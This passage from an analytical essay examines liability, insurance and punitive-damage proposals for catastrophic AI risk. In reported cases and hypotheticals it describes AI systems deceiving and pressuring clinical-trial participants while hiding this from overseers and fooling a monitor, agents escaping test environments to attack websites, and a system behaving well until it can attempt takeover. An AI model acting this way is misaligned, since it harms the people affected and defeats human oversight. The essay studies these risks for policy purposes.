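| Insurer can check the precaution | $140 million | $70 million | $70 million |
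| Insurer can't check | $140 million | $140 million | None |

If the insurer can check whether the start-up has taken a precaution, one that used to lose the start-up money becomes clearly worth buying. If it can't, the start-up has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard. The premium would still do some good by driving out systems that earn less than $140 million a year, much as the Texas rule drove out weak producers.

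Insurance premiums reflect the damages courts are likely to award, even when those are too low. If courts award $1.5 million per death, the precaution cuts the premium by only $7.5 million, so the start-up still doesn't buy it. Compulsory insurance therefore makes the valuation method matter again for companies too poor to pay the full damages themselves.

To set the premium, the insurer has to estimate how likely an incident is, how many people it would harm, what courts would award, and how often the developer would have to pay. It also needs to know which precautions are in place and how much each one helps. For the screening in the running example, the insurer could send the model test requests for help with dangerous biology and count how many get through. It would be much harder to estimate how much the screening lowers the chance of a real attack. An insurer that greatly underestimates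 the risk will offer a discount too small to persuade the start-up to buy the precaution.

Texas insurers had an easier job than insurers of AI developers would, because they could look up how many wells a company had, how deep the wells were and which rules the company had broken. Unlike with ordinary liability insurance, an insurer that paid the state under a Texas bond could demand the money back from the producer, so the producer had more reason to be careful than an insured AI developer would have.

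Weil proposes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not get insurance could deploy the model only if investors put up enough capital instead. This would give a more cautious party a say in deployment, which is useful if developers underestimate their own risks. Requiring a company to hold more assets removes the need for an insurer to check its precautions. Economists disagree about whether insurance or asset requirements work better, and Trout reports that the answer may depend on whether companies have more control over the likelihood of an accident or over its size.

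### When insurance makes an industry safer

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that compulsory insurance reduces harm only if something already makes companies too careless and insurers do enough to outweigh the moral hazard that their cover creates. Insurers can make a company pay part of each loss, inspect its practices, refuse to cover it, or reject a claim if it broke the policy's terms. They can also pay for safety research. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

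Insurers have also sometimes failed to make companies safer. Some have underpriced risks to win customers. Others have encouraged companies to avoid liability by completing checklists or hiding information.

Trout expects insurance to help least where the victims are customers, whom the market already protects somewhat. It could help most with rare disasters that harm outsiders. Several pressures lead AI developers to neglect these disasters. Developers are racing for market share, and safety research costs money now while many of its benefits go to competitors. One company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation, but that company would bear only part of the damage. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and managers may move on before a disaster happens. With insurance, the company pays some of the cost of a possible disaster this year, through its premium.

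Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay the damages it owes, was not the largest of these problems. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a major accident. In 2025 he was unsure whether OpenAI or Anthropic could survive a sudden bill of $20 billion. Anthropic now has enough cash to survive one.

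He chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, so his argument has little bearing on larger harms. At $14 million per death, every developer would be judgment-proof against most of the cost of an attack that killed 100,000 people. The argument does show how little ordinary insurance could add for the richest developers. If a developer with $300 billion of its own also had $20 billion of cover, the money would run out at about 22,900 deaths instead of 21,400. For the start-up with $1 billion, the same cover would raise the threshold from 71 deaths to 1,500.

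Trout therefore prefers a narrow requirement to a broad one. A few major developers would have to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. They would buy this cover from a single specialised insurer, which they might own together. With no rivals, that insurer would have no reason to underprice the risk to win business. A developer could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would mostly be moving its own money around.

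### The insurance that developers can buy now

Insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. Older policies rarely mentioned it, which left room to argue that a general liability policy covered an injury caused by a chatbot. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are starting to mention AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to include it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes the cover for bodily injury and property damage that a developer would need in a wrongful death suit.

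The standard definition of generative AI in Verisk's exclusions includes any machine-learning model that can create content such as text, images or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. By July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, a lawyer told Insurance Journal for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Some insurers go further and exclude any claim that involves the use or development of AI, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

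Catastrophes were largely uninsured even before these changes. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one error. If the limit is $5 million per claim and one error leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. For the 1,000 deaths in the running example, that would be $5,000 per death.

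Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover others' losses without limit. After a disaster, the businesses it indemnified could compete with injured people for Anthropic's assets.

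Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the government should help build a stronger AI insurance market, mainly so that businesses keep adopting AI. The insurers' retreat has mixed effects on safety. A rich developer that loses its cover has to pay for its own accidents, which strengthens its incentive to prevent them. A poor developer could not pay for a large accident itself, and once it loses its cover, no insurer has a reason to inspect it.

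### Pools, bonds and government cover

The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, even though insurers say they can't price a disaster that has never happened. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The first estimates would probably be poor, but if several insurers priced the same scenario and one developer's figure came out much higher than another's, that difference would be worth investigating.

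*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for the leading AI companies. It would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. Developers understand the technology better than outside insurers do, and each would have money at stake in the others' behaviour, as nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. If five developers each promised $20 billion, the combined $100 billion could pay for about 7,100 deaths valued at $14 million each. However, the developers would be judging their competitors, and might agree on standards that suited all of them.

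Catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes, could bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. Suppose investors put up $10 billion and lose it all if a defined AI disaster occurs. If they think the yearly chance is 1%, they will want at least $100 million a year on top of ordinary interest. A developer that convinced them the chance was 0.5% would save $50 million a year. The bond would have to define the disaster in a way that left little room for dispute, which is easier to do for the strength of an earthquake than for an AI system's part in an attack.

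Only a government could insure losses larger than private investors will cover. Trout has proposed that the government charge developers premiums based on their risk, which would work like a tax on danger and could fund safety research. Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people. The fair premium would be $14 billion a year if each death is valued at $14 million, or $1.5 billion if each is valued at $1.5 million. Without insurance, a developer with $300 billion would face the same expected damages under either value, because both totals exceed what it could pay. With insurance, its premium would be about nine times higher under the larger value. Charging for risk in advance is therefore one way to make the value placed on a death affect a developer's incentives even for the largest disasters, provided the developer can afford the premium.

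The government would have to estimate the one-in-1,000 figure without any record of such disasters, and developers would lobby for a lower one. Free cover would be worse than none, because developers who expect taxpayers to rescue them have even less reason to prevent a disaster. Trout calls this problem charity hazard.

Some disasters would leave no insurer or government able to pay compensation and no court able to enforce a damages award. Weil calls the risk of harms this large "uninsurable risk", and wants courts to make developers pay for it before such a harm occurs, through punitive damages for near misses.

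## Charging near misses for the catastrophe that did not happen

Tort law ordinarily awards no damages for a danger that passed without causing harm. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court refused damages for distress to a railway worker who had breathed asbestos dust for three years and feared cancer but had no symptoms. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Court let those whose reports had gone to businesses claim damages, but not the 6,332 whose reports had never left the agency's files. It said a risk of future harm can't by itself support a claim for damages, though it can justify an order to stop the danger if the risk is substantial and imminent.

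Changing that rule would achieve little on its own. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on each person. If a death is valued at $14 million, the damages for that risk are $14 per person. Nobody would sue for $14, even though the total across 8 billion people is $112 billion.

### The suit to halt development

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits took the other route that the Supreme Court described. On 12 November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court, seeking a court order but no damages. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The order would also stop AI systems from independently researching more capable systems, according to EconoTimes'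 *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which does not allow private plaintiffs to recover damages. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health or enjoyment. Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors about the limits of insurance, as well as an estimate by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

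The plaintiffs first have to show that they lost money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, so the plaintiffs may well meet this requirement.

The breadth of the order is a bigger problem. The nonprofits can cite AI agents that escaped from tests and attacked government websites, but those incidents would better support an order against careless testing than one against all new models. California courts can also decline to use this law to settle complicated questions of economic policy. Even a complete victory would bind only the defendants, so other developers could continue. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are wary of the idea that anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. No court had ruled and no defendant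 had filed a response when Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) covered the case the following day.

Unlike damages, an order of this kind works even against a developer that could never pay for the catastrophe, and it doesn't require the judge to put a price on a death. But a ban treats a careful developer and a careless one alike, so it gives neither a reason to find safer ways of building the same system.

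State governments are asking for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing suggests Florida's motion mattered, but OpenAI was also under pressure over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, seeking penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values.

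### Weil's proposal

Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to charge developers for catastrophic risks when they are sued over a smaller harm. In Weil's main example, a company has an AI system run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and fools the simpler AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants become seriously ill and sue.

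Each participant has suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is

0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Weil would add this amount as punitive damages, which comes to $20 million per participant, or 200 times the compensation. The developer would pay for the risk it took, even though the catastrophe never happened.

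A charge of $2 billion is enough only if the near miss was certain to happen. Let N be the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, judged at the time the developer deployed the system, and let w be the probability of a near miss that reaches court. For the developer's expected payment to equal N, each near miss must carry

N / w.

If w is one in ten, the charge for the clinical trial is $20 billion, or 2,000 times compensation. A developer that faced a charge of only $2 billion would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of what the risk is worth. If the system is likely to cause several near misses, the court should divide N by the expected number of them.

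Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer could have expected to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe, and equals one when there is only one kind of injury. If w is one in ten, CT is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Each participant then receives a tenth of N, or $200 million, and all hundred together receive $20 billion.

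Weil later describes estimating CT as working out how much harm the system has actually done. That would make CT $10 million and reduce the charge to $2 billion, as in his example. Courts would have to use expected harm, as Weil originally defined CT, or developers would pay too little whenever near misses were not certain to happen.

### How the value of a death changes the charge

The choice between lost earnings and the value of a statistical life (VSL) makes no difference to what a developer pays after a disaster that bankrupts it under either measure. Weil's charge makes the choice matter again, because it is a small fraction of the total harm. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. If the near miss is certain, the charge is

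8,000 × $14 million = $112 billion

at the illustrative VSL, or $12 billion at the illustrative lost-earnings figure of $1.5 million.

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil imagined a developer whose project has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. The project is worth $50 billion to the developer on average, so a charge of $112 billion would make it abandon the project, but a charge of $12 billion would not. Weil considers the project a bad bet for the world, but tort law's usual way of valuing a death would let it go ahead.

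A worldwide VSL would be lower than the American one because output per person worldwide is about a sixth of the American level. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, the worldwide average is about $2.3 million and the charge about $19 billion, which would not stop the project either. Lost earnings would shrink in the same way. A court that used American values for everyone would make the same moral choice that American agencies make when they value rich and poor Americans equally. None of these figures includes people who would have been born later, whom Weil counts among the losses from extinction.

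The VSL means little for large risks of death, but people could afford to pay $14 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. Charging for such a small risk beforehand therefore uses the VSL for something close to its original purpose.

The dollar value assigned to each death also affects which disasters Weil's charge would cover. His original paper treated harms above $1 trillion as uninsurable. In the AXRP interview, he said that current insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion and suggested starting near that figure, with a higher threshold for developers that could show they had more cover. At $14 million per death, about 700 deaths would be enough to pass a $10 billion threshold, while at $1.5 million it would take almost 6,700. Weil thinks courts should count the value of people's lives to themselves anyway, and that leaving it out matters more for catastrophes.

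### Who estimates the probability

Raising the value of a death from $1.5 million to $14 million multiplies the charge by about nine. Disagreement about the probability can change the charge far more. If experts' estimates of the chance that a near miss would have become a $1 trillion catastrophe range from one in a million to one in a hundred, the charge could range from $1 million to $10 billion.

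Weil would have juries estimate the risk after hearing experts from each side. Jurors would decide how much risk a reasonable developer would have seen in the particular system at the time of deployment. Amodei's 25% would not answer that question, because it concerns whether AI in general will end in disaster. Safety researchers could help by testing the system for particular routes to catastrophe, estimating for each route the chance that the system was capable of following it and the chance that a capable system would do so. If those chances were 10% and 2%, the route would carry a 0.2% risk, the same figure as in the clinical-trial example. Weil treats the sum over all the tested routes as a minimum, because testers will miss some routes.

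Hindsight could distort jurors' estimate of the danger in either direction. Jurors who have just heard how a system deceived sick people may exaggerate the danger. The developer could reply that this system was never going to cause a catastrophe, since it failed in a small way first. Weil wants juries to ignore both that reaction and that argument, and to judge the danger by what the developer knew or should have known. Jurors can still use the failure to see which dangers the developer should have tested for.

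Weil thinks individual juries can be quite inaccurate as long as they are not biased in one direction, because a developer responds to the award it expects. But the awards also have to differ between safe and dangerous systems. Suppose half of all developers run a 0.3% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the other half run a 0.1% risk, and juries charge all of them $2 billion. The average charge is correct, but a developer that cuts its risk from 0.3% to 0.1% still pays the same amount. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects something similar. He thinks the estimates would be so erratic that developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures.

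A fixed formula would reduce the variation. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone, and would multiply damages for each item that applies. Weil finds this formula arbitrary and notes that many of the items are matters of degree. A legislature could still enact a better formula and leave juries to fill in a few numbers, though he doesn't think anyone knows enough to write one yet.

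Trout would base the estimate on a regular survey of experts instead of leaving it to juries. The government would use the survey to set its premium, which it would charge as a fee for every large training run. Under a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy if most other respondents are honest too. Developers would take part because they know the most about their systems, but a developer's own answers might not count towards its fee.

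Surveying experts can't produce knowledge that nobody has, and Trout accepts that the scoring method needs more testing. But the fee for the clinical-trial system would be $2 billion whether or not a near miss happened, and the developer could lower it only by persuading the experts that the risk had fallen.

### Whether near misses will happen

Weil's charge depends on developers expecting near misses. Near misses don't have to occur often, and they may never occur if the threat of punitive damages makes developers careful enough. But a developer that is sure its system will either work properly or fail catastrophically has no reason to worry about the charge.

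AI systems already fail in small ways. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. The nonprofits cite reports in their own suit that developers were investigating thousands of cases in which AI systems acted outside human control. If even a few such cases each year led to claims for damages, w would not be the weak point of Weil's proposal.

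The attack on Hugging Face looks like a near miss in Weil's sense, since the agents did limited damage while nobody was controlling them. California is asking for civil penalties, which the Unfair Competition Law sets at up to $2,500 per violation, regardless of how likely something worse was. Under Weil's proposal, Hugging Face could sue for its own losses plus a share of N, and the outcome would depend largely on what agents with those abilities might have done elsewhere.

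These incidents are less informative about the most dangerous systems. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, worried that a very capable system might behave well until it could do serious harm without anyone stopping it. Weil replied that such a system might attempt a takeover too early and fail, or pursue only a short-term goal, even if that meant getting caught. He also admitted that some kinds of catastrophe may have no near misses, and that other policies would have to deal with those. A biological attack may be one of them. If the pathogen doesn't work, there may be no injured person to sue, and people outside the developer may never learn that its model helped the attacker.

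Courts would not hold developers liable for some of the risks they create. In Weil's example, Meta releases a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. A court could hold OpenAI liable for the harm, but not Meta, because Meta's connection to the harm is too indirect.

### Suppressing the small harms

A developer could also reduce its liability by preventing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In the clinical-trial example, suppose the developer blocks the system from contacting patients directly. This cuts w from 10% to 1% but doesn't change the system's tendency to deceive people, so N stays at $2 billion. If courts kept the charge at $20 billion, the developer's expected payment would fall from $2 billion to $200 million.

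Weil's formula is meant to prevent this. When near misses become ten times rarer, N/w becomes ten times larger, so the charge rises to $200 billion and the expected payment stays at $2 billion. To apply the formula, the court has to know w, the probability of the near miss. The developer would want the court to believe w was high, because a high w lowers the charge. But arguing that its system was very likely to deceive patients would make the developer look reckless.

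Weil's other answer is to charge more for injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. In the formula, EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce it by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms the system might cause.

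Suppose the clinical-trial system could deceive patients or miscalculate their doses, each with a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm. Making the system more honest would also make a catastrophe much less likely, while correcting its arithmetic would reduce that risk only slightly.

| Failure | Elasticity | Charge without weighting | Charge with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceives patients | 1 | $10 billion | $16.7 billion |
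| Miscalculates doses | 0.2 | $10 billion | $3.3 billion |

The developer's expected payment is $2 billion with or without the weighting, but the weighting assigns most of it to the deception. If courts left the charges unchanged, eliminating dose errors would save the developer $333 million in expected punitive damages, compared with $1 billion without the weighting.

This method is weaker when one injury can have several remedies. Training the system to be honest and blocking its messages would both protect patients from deception, but only the training would do much to prevent a catastrophe. A court would have to predict which remedy a developer under financial pressure would choose, which is often the cheaper one. Weil acknowledges that the cheapest way to prevent small harms may do little to prevent large ones, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. But the charge itself would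 encourage developers to look for such remedies.

### Whether the developer could pay

A near miss is by definition a harm that the developer can pay for, but the charge attached to it may not be. The start-up with $1 billion from the earlier examples could not pay even the $2 billion charge. If A is the most a developer can pay, its expected payment for the catastrophic risk is

w · min(N/w, A) = min(N, w·A).

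The developer's expected payment never exceeds w·A, however large the risk. The table applies this to a developer that can pay $300 billion and runs a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction.

| Chance of a near miss that reaches court (w) | Charge at $1.5 million per death | Charge at $14 million per death | Expected payment at $1.5 million | Expected payment at $14 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
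| Certain | $12 billion | $112 billion | $12 billion | $112 billion |
| 1 in 2 | $24 billion | $224 billion | $12 billion | $112 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $120 billion | $1.1 trillion | $12 billion | $30 billion |
| 1 in 25 | $300 billion | $2.8 trillion | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $1.2 trillion | $11.2 trillion | $3 billion | $3 billion |

When w is one in ten, the higher value of a death raises the expected payment from $12 billion to $30 billion, which is still too little to stop the $50 billion project. When w is one in 25 or less, the choice of value makes no difference.

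The higher value can weaken the incentive to reduce the risk. With w at one in ten, suppose the developer could halve the chance of extinction. At $1.5 million per death, its expected payment would fall from $12 billion to $6 billion. At $14 million, the charge would fall from $1.1 trillion to $560 billion, which is still more than the developer has, so it would save nothing. Once the charge exceeds what a developer can pay, the developer saves more by making near misses rarer than by moderately reducing the catastrophic risk.

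Weil's charge therefore works best for small risks. Even if a near miss is certain, $300 billion would not cover the charge for an extinction risk above about one in 370,000 at $14 million per death, or one in 40,000 at $1.5 million. A developer that believed its system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone would face a charge far beyond its means at either value. Weil accepts that the award would be too large to collect when the risk is very high. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the charge, but Weil puts the usual limit of current policies at $10 billion, which is half of what the clinical-trial case requires when w is one in ten.

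### What would have to change in the law

Weil wants strict liability for training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable abilities, and considers this a modest step for courts, though one they are unlikely to take soon. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability would duplicate insurance on a large scale, and that the extra cost could exceed the benefit of greater safety. This objection is serious for ordinary injuries but has less force against a charge for catastrophes too large for any insurance to cover.

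The punitive charge would require much larger changes to the law. Courts would have to award punitive damages without proof of recklessness and accept ratios of punitive to compensatory damages far above nine to one. At nine to one, a court could add at most $90 million in the clinical-trial case, or 4.5% of the $2 billion charge.

Some precedent supports considering harm that did not happen. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions if it had worked. But the Court later explained in *Philip Morris v. Williams* that it had meant potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be people outside the lawsuit, so a $2 billion award to 100 patients would be hard to defend under that reading.

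Weil doesn't expect judges to adopt his proposal. He said in the AXRP interview that "you should not expect this change to happen from courts", and he points out that judges have not followed Polinsky and Shavell on punitive damages either. State legislatures could remove the recklessness requirement. A statute would also give developers advance notice of the charge, which might meet part of the Supreme Court's concern about fairness, although no statute can override a constitutional limit on the ratio. Legislation would also be faster. Developers need to expect the charge before they deploy a dangerous system, and a series of court decisions could take many years.

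Congress could close this route by overriding state law. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, criticised a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation for replacing emerging forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum". He has since kept the main parts of his plan. Harvard Law School's programme for a February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists strict liability, insurance requirements and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

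## Is the expected liability large enough?

Courts do not yet hold developers liable for near misses, so expected liability depends on the harms that happen. The table shows what a developer would pay for three incidents under the measures and limits described so far. It uses a multiplier of four, which is correct if the developer pays for one harm in four. The last two columns multiply damages based on the value of a statistical life (VSL) by four, then apply either a $1 billion cap or a $300 billion limit on what the developer can pay.

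| Incident | Lost earnings | VSL | VSL with the multiplier | $1 billion cap | $300 billion of payable assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death | $1.5 million | $14 million | $56 million | $56 million | $56 million |
| 1,000 deaths | $1.5 billion | $14 billion | $56 billion | $1 billion | $56 billion |
| 1 million deaths | $1.5 trillion | $14 trillion | $56 trillion | $1 billion | $300 billion |

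Because the developer pays nothing for three out of four harms, its average cost is a quarter of these amounts. With $300 billion and no cap, it pays an average of $14 million per death in the first two incidents, which gives it the right incentive. In the largest incident, it pays an average of $75,000 per death, or $250 with the cap.

Even the $300 billion may be too high. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes find ways to limit a company's liability for very large harms, because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

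### A risk of a million deaths

Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance each year of killing a million people, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents 500 expected deaths a year, which are worth $7 billion at $14 million each. A developer that can pay $300 billion saves at most

0.05% × $300 billion = $150 million a year,

even if it always has to pay. That is $300,000 per life saved, not far above the $200,000 that General Motors used in its analysis of fuel fires.

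If the precaution costs $1 billion a year, it costs $2 million per life saved, well below any official VSL. A strictly liable developer would still skip it unless it had at least $2 trillion to lose. A negligence rule doesn't solve the problem either. At $14 million per death, a court applying the Hand formula would compare a burden of $1 billion with a benefit of $7 billion and find the developer negligent. But the developer's expected damages for being negligent are only 0.1% of $300 billion, or $300 million a year, so it still saves money by skipping the precaution. At $1.5 million per death, the benefit is only $750 million, less than the burden, so the court wouldn't find the developer negligent.

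These savings are the most a developer would pay, and it may choose to spend much less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result on information security spending. Under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% of the expected loss, because each further dollar buys less protection. For the developer facing an expected loss of $300 million a year, that limit is about $110 million. The rule assumes that spending can rise gradually, so a single precaution that halves the risk can still be worth up to half of the expected loss, as in the example.

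### What society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much of its income a country should give up to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

In Jones's model, a representative person earns y and chooses how much of it, x, to spend on safety. They maximise

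u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] · β · V,

where u is the wellbeing they get from consumption, δ(x) is the risk of extinction, V is the value of the rest of their life and β discounts the future. Spending reduces the risk according to

δ(x) = δ₀ · [(1 − φ) + φ · e^(−αx)].

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effective the spending is.

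In Jones's baseline, there is a one-off risk of 1% at the end of ten years, and half of that risk is removable. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to people who are not yet born. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how this percentage changes with the assumptions.

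| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2% |
| Future people count as much as today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

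These figures look too high for a risk of 1%. In the baseline, Americans would give up about $134,000 each over ten years to lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $33,000 per person. The cause seems to be that the model measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which overstates the value of a life tenfold. With this corrected, the right amount to spend would be 15.8% of GDP for a risk of 10% and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. A risk of 1% would justify no spending, unless the first dollars spent on safety are much more effective than the model assumes.

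Jones's conclusion that society should spend heavily can still hold after this correction, because many researchers think the risk is well above 1%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. It is much harder to estimate how effective the spending would be, since nobody has ever spent a year's GDP on AI safety.

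The value placed on a life matters as much here as in court. At a risk of 10%, optimal spending in the corrected model is 15.8% of GDP if a life is worth $10 million, and zero if it is worth $1.5 million.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that even if advanced AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, society should develop it only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. They call the present underinvestment in safety research "colossal".

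A later paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models how a single developer should divide its computing power. The developer initially gives 50% to making its models more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, raising the safety share to about 15% by giving customers less cuts that chance to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early cuts it to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, the early approach cuts it to 14%. The risk figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates. They illustrate that tripling safety research could be worthwhile and still leave a large risk of catastrophe.

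### What developers spend

The best public figure for a developer's safety effort covers one company for about a week. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026, relying on best-effort labels to decide which work counted as safety (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

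The share is also a poor measure of total effort. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training the most advanced models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A team of 50 people studying how models deceive their users might use very little computing power, while one large training run might use a lot and make the model only slightly safer.

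The 6% figure can be roughly converted into dollars. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and Gan calculates from its accounts that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of the year went to something other than serving paying customers. If three-quarters of the $5.56 billion paid for research, 6% of that research spending would be about $250 million a quarter, or $1 billion a year. The true figure could be lower, because free users and internal tools also use some of the computing power, or higher, because this estimate leaves out salaries.

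One billion dollars is about 0.003% of American GDP. If ten companies each spent that much, the total would be about 0.03%, far below any positive amount in Jones's table. But $1 billion is more than three times the $300 million of expected liability in the example of a million deaths. Anthropic therefore either expects to pay for many other harms or has reasons besides liability to spend on safety. One such reason is that a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell.

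There is even less evidence for other companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts their publications, but a company can publish a lot of inexpensive safety research or keep its most useful work secret. Pledges are easier to find than records of what companies have done. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. In 2024, a group of scientists that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. At 6% of research computing, Anthropic would be far short of that, though a share of computing is not directly comparable to a share of the budget.

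### When a provider passes its liability on

A developer often sells access to its AI to firms that build products on it, so a law that makes the developer liable may change who pays without changing how much anyone spends on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* shows when this happens. In its economic model, both the developer and the firms can spend money to make the AI safer, and each firm negotiates its access fee with the developer.

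Suppose first that the firms already pay for accidents, and a new law moves part of that liability to the provider. The provider raises its fees by the same amount. If the firms expected to pay $10 million a year and the law shifts $6 million of it, the fees rise by $6 million. Everyone's profits and safety spending stay the same.

A law that makes the provider pay for harms that nobody paid for before can change safety spending, but it doesn't always raise it. Safety spending in the model rises with

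(1 − a − w) · b,

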